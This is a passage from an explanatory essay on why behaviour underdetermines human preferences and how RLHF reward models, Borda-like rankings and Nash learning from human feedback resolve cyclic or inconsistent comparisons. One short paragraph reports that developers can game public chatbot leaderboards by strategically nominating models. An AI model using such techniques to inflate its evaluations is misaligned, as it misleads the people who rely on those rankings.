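4. A reasonable explanation is probably more complicated, because it must also record how large each bias is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's biases would contain a huge number of such details.

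The first three steps assume a programming language in which a few basic operations are short, since one could design a language that made any chosen explanation simple. The fourth step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with informal arguments. Their result about opposite preferences doesn't depend on that conjecture. Reversing both parts of an explanation takes very little code, so simplicity can hardly distinguish the man who wants to be slim from the man who wants bacon.

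Other measures of simplicity do not seem to help. Armstrong and Mindermann show that absurd explanations are still among the simplest when the measure includes a program's running time. Limiting only the complexity of the reward function favours the explanation that the person wants nothing.

One critic objects to the fourth step and suggests that the shortest description of a person's behaviour may itself be a reasonable planner applied to a reasonable reward function, because that is how the brain works. We would then have to write down this reasonable explanation before we could write down an absurd one. Armstrong replies that the reasonable explanation must also identify which actions are mistakes, and that nobody has found a simple way to derive this from behaviour.

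The critic may be right about the brain, but this would only make the reasonable explanation about as simple as the absurd ones, and its opposite would still be almost as simple. The critic also argues that if this were a real problem, it would undermine Occam's razor everywhere, because we can reverse two parts of any scientific theory so that the changes cancel out. In physics, though, two theories with identical predictions are usually equally good for building a bridge, whereas a friend who wants to help the man needs to know which half of the explanation describes what he wants. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* similarly distinguishes describing a person's preferences in order to satisfy them from describing the person in order to predict their behaviour.

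### The missing starting point

The two explanations of the man's breakfast give the similarity criterion different starting points, a preference for slimness over bacon and a preference for bacon over slimness. Each is already consistent, so its nearest replacement is itself. The criterion therefore produces two exact matches that favor opposite actions. A better distance measure would not help, because the explanations differ in which preference to measure from.

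Measuring similarity to the man's behaviour instead would not solve this. A reward function on which he wants to do exactly what he does would fit his behaviour perfectly, but a friend who adopted it would never help him change anything, even habits he hates. The economists' measures of fit avoid this problem only by assuming that people usually choose what they prefer, and the critics of the inner rational agent doubt that people have a hidden ranking to recover.

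The theorem also affects Armstrong's requirement that people form new preferences without manipulation. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, he describes an agent that presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, after which the agent presses a different button. Even though we know the agent's whole program, we can describe the outsider either as overriding what the agent wants or as giving an instruction that the agent wants to follow. An advertisement that sells bacon to the man raises the same question.

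### Adding assumptions about people

Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that the task is hopeless. People constantly judge each other's wants and mistakes, and they often agree. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. For example, Armstrong notes that almost everyone considers it a bias when people's social security numbers affect the prices they are willing to pay, and thinks people are less rational when drunk.

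In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) asked subjects to infer other people's preferences from their choices. The subjects explained the choices partly by systematic departures from the best action, and seemed to allow for these departures when inferring preferences. So a system could copy human judgements about which actions are lapses, but these judgements vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite differences between American and Indian explanations of the same behaviour, and disagreements over Allais's gambles, where an argument could change a person's view of what was rational. Anyone building such a system would therefore have to decide whose judgements to copy, and which arguments those people should hear before judging.

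Another reply is to look inside the person. In an example from the same paper, Alice is playing poker with Bob. She has very strong cards, but Bob has been betting confidently. She calls, which ends the hand. She may want the money and think her cards will win, or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win and think from his confidence that he will. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether she estimates her chances of winning from the cards and calls when her chances are good, or estimates them from Bob's behaviour and calls when her chances are bad.

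This is why Armstrong's method begins with mental models. Two people can behave identically while imagining different things as good, so evidence about their thoughts can help us choose between explanations that fit their behaviour equally well. But we have to know what the parts of the program or brain represent. We also have to assume that people prefer what they imagine as better, which Armstrong acknowledges is a choice. It is a reasonable choice, and most people would make it about the man at breakfast if they learned that he lay awake wishing he were slimmer.

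Researchers have continued to work around the theorem. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts that behaviour and simplicity are not enough to identify a person's reward, and proposes training a system on tasks where the reward is already known or people can label it. The system learns directly how behaviour relates to reward, without a separate theory of human error. This should work best when people make similar mistakes in the training tasks and in ordinary life. The labels supply the normative assumptions. If we tell someone to reach the exit of a maze, we know the goal and can see how they go wrong, but to label the man's breakfast, someone must already have decided whether eating bacon was a mistake.

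Even a correct account of how people choose leaves some freedom. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) considers someone who chooses well apart from random variation of a known kind. However much data we have, we can change the reward function r to

r(s, a) + Φ(s) − β × (the expected value of Φ in the next situation)

without changing the behaviour. Here s is the situation, a is the action, β discounts the future, and Φ is any function that assigns a number to each situation. For example, we could give the man 10 extra points whenever he is in the kitchen and take away the discounted equivalent whenever he takes a step that leads there. The changes cancel out, so he acts as before.

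Researchers usually remove this freedom by adding a condition that selects one reward function. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the original method chose the one under which the observed behaviour scored better than the alternatives by a margin. This is a tie-breaking rule, similar to those in earlier cases. The same paper reports a proof that observing people in sufficiently different environments can make the inferred reward usable in new ones, even when it is not unique. That helps when we know how people choose, but both explanations of the man's breakfast remain possible in every environment.

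A unique answer can also be wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that if the assumed model of how a person chooses is mistaken, the calculation still produces a well-defined reward function, but it may not be the person's own.

A system could instead keep every explanation that fits. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) does this for a related problem, inferring what an AI agent believes about the world. It examines the range of actions the agent might take, given all the beliefs compatible with its past behaviour. A friend could look for actions that are tolerable under both explanations of the man's breakfast, such as leaving the fridge alone and asking him what he wants. But the friend must first rule out countless other explanations that fit the man's behaviour just as well, including the one on which he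 wants to ride dolphins.

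## Reward models trained on inconsistent comparisons

Armstrong's synthesis is still a research proposal, but AI developers already turn inconsistent human judgements into a single consistent scale when they train chatbots. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People read two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers then train a reward model, usually a neural network, to score answers so that the scores match those choices as closely as possible. Finally, they train the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from how it wrote before.

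Scores are numbers, so they cannot run in a circle. If the comparisons do, fitting the scores selects a coherent replacement for them.

### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula, which predicts that people will prefer answer i to answer j with probability

σ(s_i − s_j), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ),

and s_i and s_j are the scores. Equal scores predict an even split, and a lead of 1 predicts that 73% will prefer the higher-scoring answer. According to *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), the formula assumes that the difference in quality between two answers varies from one judgement to the next in a particular way, known as a logistic distribution. A different assumption would give a different curve.

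Developers choose the scores that make the observed choices most probable. This is the same as minimising

Σ n_ij × [p_ij log(p_ij/q_ij) + (1 − p_ij) log((1 − p_ij)/(1 − q_ij))],

where n_ij is how often people compared i with j, p_ij is the share who preferred i, and q_ij is the share that the scores predict. The bracket is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the rain forecast, with the original and the replacement in opposite roles. Fitting a reward model therefore applies the similarity criterion, with a distance measure that weights each pair by how often somebody asked about it.

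The best fit is usually unique. *Bradley-Terry Rankings for Recommender Systems Across Dataset Taxonomies* (2026) credits Zermelo with proving that the likelihood has a single maximum. The best-fitting scores are unique, apart from an added constant, if each group beats the other at least once however we split the answers into two groups. If nobody compared the two groups, we could raise every score in one of them without changing any prediction. If one group won every comparison with the other, raising its scores would always improve the fit, so the scores would grow without limit. This happens even with consistent preferences, such as always preferring a to b, b to c and a to c, while a cycle over the same three answers has a finite best fit.

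Developers often handle the exceptions by penalising large scores. *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (2026), which ranks language models, strengthens this penalty when the fit gives infinite scores or the comparisons fall into separate groups. If two groups were never compared with each other, a penalty on squared scores gives them the same average score, although nothing in the data supports this. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) describes a variant that can instead report a pair as undecidable when there are too few comparisons.

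### Asking about one pair more often

Suppose 70% of people prefer answer a to answer b, 70% prefer b to c, and 70% prefer c to a. At the best fit, a small change in any score must not improve the likelihood. For each answer i, this means that

Σ n_ij × (p_ij − σ(s_i − s_j)) = 0, summing over the other answers j.

In other words, each answer must win as many comparisons as the scores predict.

If people compare every pair equally often, each answer wins 70% of its comparisons with one rival and 30% with the other. Equal scores predict that it wins half its comparisons with each, which gives the same total number of wins. All three answers therefore get the same score, as they did under least squares.

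Now suppose the developers ask about a and b ten times as often as about the other pairs, and people's preferences stay the same.

1. The condition for c is σ(s_c − s_a) + σ(s_c − s_b) = 0.7 + 0.3 = 1. This holds only if c's score is exactly halfway between the other two, so we can set s_c = 0, s_a = x and s_b = −x.
2. The condition for a is 10σ(2x) + σ(x) = 10 × 0.7 + 0.3 = 7.3.
3. The solution is x ≈ 0.357, since 10 × 0.671 + 0.588 ≈ 7.30.

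The scores are about 0.36 for a, 0 for c and −0.36 for b. The resulting order, a-c-b, contradicts the majorities for b over c and c over a. By a count of reversals it would be one of the three orderings farthest from people's preferences. Renaming the answers gives the results for the other pairs:

| Pair asked about ten times as often | Order of the scores | Majorities contradicted |
|---|---|---|
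| None | All equal | None reversed, but all lost |
| a and b | a, c, b | b over c, c over a |
| b and c | b, a, c | c over a, a over b |
| c and a | c, b, a | a over b, b over c |

Even if the developers ask just eleven questions about a and b for every ten about each other pair, the order is still a-c-b, with scores of about 0.025, 0 and −0.025. If they ask about a and b half as often as about each other pair, the order becomes b-c-a, which contradicts only one majority. Collecting more data in the same proportions will not help, because the scores will converge to the same values.

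Training the language model can turn a small difference in scores into a large difference in behaviour. In the standard version, the tuned model gives each answer with a frequency proportional to its old frequency times e^(score/τ), where τ is the strength of the penalty for change. If the model used to give the three answers equally often, τ is 0.1, and the scores are 0.36, 0 and −0.36, it now gives answer a about 97% of the time, although 70% of people prefer c to a. If all the scores are equal, the model keeps its old frequencies.

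The developers' choice of questions therefore determines the replacement, as the choice of lottery pairs did for Allais's gambles. Researchers often treat this choice as a matter of efficiency. For example, *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) tests ranking methods that compare random pairs or every pair. If preferences are consistent and fit the formula, the choice mainly affects how precise the scores are, but if preferences form a cycle, it can determine which answer ranks first.

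### Ranking by total wins

In 2024, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved that when people compare every pair equally often, Bradley-Terry scores rank the answers by Borda count, which is the sum of an answer's winning percentages against all the others. This follows from the condition above, because an answer's predicted number of wins rises with its score. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) restates the proof and warns that the result may not hold when people compare some pairs more often than others.

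A Borda ranking can overrule a majority even when the preferences contain no cycle. Suppose 100 people rank three answers as follows:

- 45 rank them a-b-c.
- 10 rank them a-c-b.
- 5 rank them b-a-c.
- 40 rank them b-c-a.

Then 55% prefer a to b, 60% prefer a to c, and 90% prefer b to c. The majorities fit the order a-b-c, but b has more total wins, with 45 + 90 = 135 percentage points to a's 55 + 60 = 115. The fitted scores are about 1.25 for b, 0.96 for a and 0 for c, so b comes first, though a would have come first if nobody had asked about c.

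On public leaderboards, which rank chatbots by people's comparisons, developers can exploit this sensitivity to the list of options. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) finds that strategically nominating models can raise one of them by up to 15 places. Giving more weight to first places reduces the maximum to 8.

The Borda winner, b, may still be the better answer. Forty people rank a last, while only ten rank b last, so a developer who wants to avoid disappointing people has a reason to choose b. But reward fitting selects the Borda winner automatically, and a developer who only set out to match people's preferences may not know that they have made this choice.

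### Disagreement and inconsistency

Everyone in the last example had a consistent ranking, but the majority preferences of such a group can still form a cycle, just as the woman's rankings of the flats by rent, size and journey produced one. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if no pair is evenly split, a reward model can match every majority only when the majorities contain no cycle. This holds for any way of assigning scores, not just the Bradley-Terry formula.

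They also divided people at random among the six possible rankings of three answers, and about 6% of the divisions gave such a cycle. In their model, a cycle somewhere becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows. However, the model limits how much better one answer can be than another, whereas chatbots can produce answers that almost everyone would reject.

The percentages sometimes show whether disagreement between people is enough to explain the cycle. A consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so if everyone is consistent, the three majorities can't add up to more than 200%. In the sampling example they add up to 210%, so at least 10% of people must hold all three circular preferences themselves. If each majority were 65%, the total would be 195%, and consistent people could have produced the cycle.

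The same test applies to one person who answers differently on different occasions. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) describes a model in which someone draws a consistent ranking at random for each choice. Under this model, a cycle at 65% could come from one person who sometimes cares most about clarity, sometimes about detail and sometimes about tone.

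A reward model trained only on the pooled choices can't distinguish disagreement between people from one person's inconsistency, but the two call for different responses. If people disagree, developers could give each user a different chatbot or look for a fair compromise. If one person contradicts herself, developers could ask her again, and may find she has no settled preference.

Both problems appear in PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries described what they want from AI systems and rated the systems' answers. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) reports that 49% of people asked for truthfulness in their descriptions, but most other values came up in fewer than a quarter of them. Even people who asked for truthfulness meant different things by it, such as cited sources, expert opinion or unpopular views.

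*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of very similar items that the same person had rated from 0 to 100, and counted ratings that differed by at least 15 points as inconsistent. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, 240 of 673 pairs (35.7%) were. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

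Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in PRISM where someone had given identical content different ratings, which makes the ratings unstable rather than cyclic. They judged that the person had no real preference in 25 cases and had formed one on the spot in another 14. If they are right, more careful fitting would not reveal what these people really wanted.

Developers could discard the most inconsistent raters, but this also changes the result. In PluriHarms, discarding them reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests, because the more consistent raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. Their consistency doesn't show that their judgement is better, since someone who rates everything as extremely harmful is also perfectly consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether such filtering improves reward models.

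*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) repeated 75 comparisons with ten people after three days, and they preferred the same answer 68% of the time. When they had first called one answer only slightly better, they preferred it again in 17 of 29 cases. This small study suggests that slight preferences should count for less than strong ones, but a dataset that records only which answer won can't distinguish them.

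### How often preferences form cycles

Measuring cycles within one person requires that person to compare all three pairs. Many training datasets don't repeat items in a way that allows this, so most recent figures come from language models that developers use as judges.

*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) had language models compare long answers to questions, and looked for three-way cycles. The cycle rate was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. A judge who tossed a coin for each pair would produce a cycle in 25% of triples. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) instead considers only cases where a small Llama-3 model preferred A to B and B to C, and finds that the model failed to prefer A to C in 10.8% of them. A judge who tossed a coin would fail in half of them.

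Cycles can also be much rarer. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), the model JEV compared 80 political science responses in every possible pair, and only 639 of the 82,160 triples (0.8%) formed a cycle. The rate probably depends on how close the options are, since the order of presentation often changed JEV's choices when its confidence was low, but rarely when it was high.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that language models were more accurate but less transitive when they reasoned step by step before comparing answers. Researchers who remove every cycle from the data may therefore remove some good judgements.

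Some apparent cycles come from combining choices made under different conditions. If a model follows one ranking with one prompt and another with a different prompt, the pooled choices can form a cycle that neither ranking contains. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) checks for this by testing each combination of prompt and presentation order separately. It finds that multiple orderings predict a model's preferences better than a single one, which suggests that a single scale can be a poor summary of a model's choices even when each underlying ranking is consistent.

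### Preferences that reward fitting reverses

So far, each answer could have any score. A real reward model must calculate scores from features of the answers so that it can score new ones, and this restriction can make it reverse even unanimous preferences. Ge, Halpern and colleagues first proved this in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), for reward models whose scores are weighted sums of features.

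Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the failure with an example that needs only one judge. The following figures illustrate it. The judge gives each answer half a point per unit of clarity and one point per unit of accuracy:

| Answer | Clarity | Accuracy | Judge's score | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
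| b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

The judge ranks the answers a-c-b and makes each comparison once. Suppose the squares of the reward model's two weights must add up to 1. The best fit gives clarity a weight of about 0.998 and accuracy 0.055, which puts b above c. Because the weights are limited and the differences between a and the other answers are so large, the fit puts nearly all the weight on clarity. Hollender and Kraiczy show that disagreement between several judges can create a similar limit even if no one imposes it.

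They apply this to systems trained on written principles, treating each principle as a voter. An answer that is more helpful and less toxic than another can then receive a lower reward. They prove that this can still happen when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or comes from a small neural network of any fixed width with bounded weights. They conjecture that the same holds for larger networks, including the transformers behind current language models.

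Changing the comparisons does help in an idealised case, where differences between answers point equally in every direction and all have the same size. A weighted sum fitted to those comparisons respects every unanimous preference. It can still overrule majorities, although Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is a fault. If two principles compete, following the majority would mean obeying a principle completely when it has 51% of the weight and ignoring it when it has 49%. Hollender and Kraiczy leave open how much a reward model's guarantees should depend on which comparisons are common.

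Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, measured such reversals in real data. They used 2,710 small elections, in each of which five people had ranked four statements written by a language model. Each trial sampled 500 elections and fitted a reward to a list of 768 numbers describing each statement. Their own method penalises reversed preferences directly:

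| Share of preferences reversed | Unanimous | Other majorities | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry fit | 2.2% | 22.7% | 17.5% |
| Nasipuri and colleagues' method | 0.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The improvement is large, but the method first has to break every cycle by dropping majority preferences. It never drops a unanimous preference, and the percentages exclude the preferences it drops. In a cycle like the one over the three flats, the tie remains, and a detail of the program breaks it.

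### Doing without a single score

Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a model to estimate the probability that a person would prefer one answer to another, instead of giving each answer a score. Two copies of the language model then compete to produce the answer that people would prefer. Training aims for a Nash equilibrium, where neither copy can do better by changing only its own answers.

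For the 70% cycle, the equilibrium is to give each answer a third of the time. Unlike the scores, this equilibrium does not depend on how often each pair is compared, as long as the estimates for all pairs are accurate. Asking about a and b ten times as often would only make the estimate for that pair more precise.

Liu and colleagues prove that if one answer beats every other by a majority, the only equilibrium is to always give that answer. If no answer does, and no pair is evenly split, every equilibrium mixes several answers. They see this mixing as a way to preserve minority preferences. But for the 100 people above, Nash learning would always give a, which 40 of them rank last, while reward fitting would favour b.

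The mixture also depends on the method. Suppose 80% of people prefer a to b, 60% prefer b to c, and 55% prefer c to a. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) proposes moving repeatedly from the current answer to one that people tend to prefer. A simple version would pick one of the other two answers at random, and switch with the probability that people prefer it. In the long run, the three methods give the answers with these frequencies:

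| Method | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, equal sampling, almost no penalty for change | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Nash learning | 22% | 11% | 67% |
| Simple chain | 44% | 23% | 32% |

Nash learning favours c because c beats a, which would otherwise be the best reply to b. The more strongly people prefer a to b, the more often it outputs c. This makes sense for a player trying not to lose a contest, but it is harder to defend as a summary of what people value.

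In Nash learning, developers usually penalize the model being trained for departing from an earlier model. According to *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026), the game then has a unique solution, but that solution depends on the earlier model and the size of the penalty, both of which the developers choose.

Much recent work is about reaching an equilibrium efficiently. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and Du, 2025) proves that one training method converges quickly if some equilibrium gives every answer a positive probability. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds more exploration of unfamiliar answers. In tests on an eight-billion-parameter Llama-3 model, this beat the versions of RLHF and Nash learning it was compared with. These results show that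 Nash learning can work in practice, but they don't show which mixture best represents a cycle.

Another approach is to learn the cycle separately, much as HodgeRank splits strengths of preference into two parts. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) tests this on artificial data, using answers rated separately on qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. It compares each pair on a different quality so that three answers form a cycle, while a fourth beats all three. The models first learned to recognise the best answer, reaching 75% accuracy, and only later learned the cycle. A chatbot can ignore the cycle when the best answer is available. Otherwise, it still needs a rule for choosing what to say, even though the model represents the conflict accurately.

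A mixture is easier to defend when the cycle comes from disagreement between people, because each group then sometimes gets the answer it prefers. When the cycle is in one woman's own preferences, a mixture means choosing her flat at random, with probabilities that depend on which method the developers picked.
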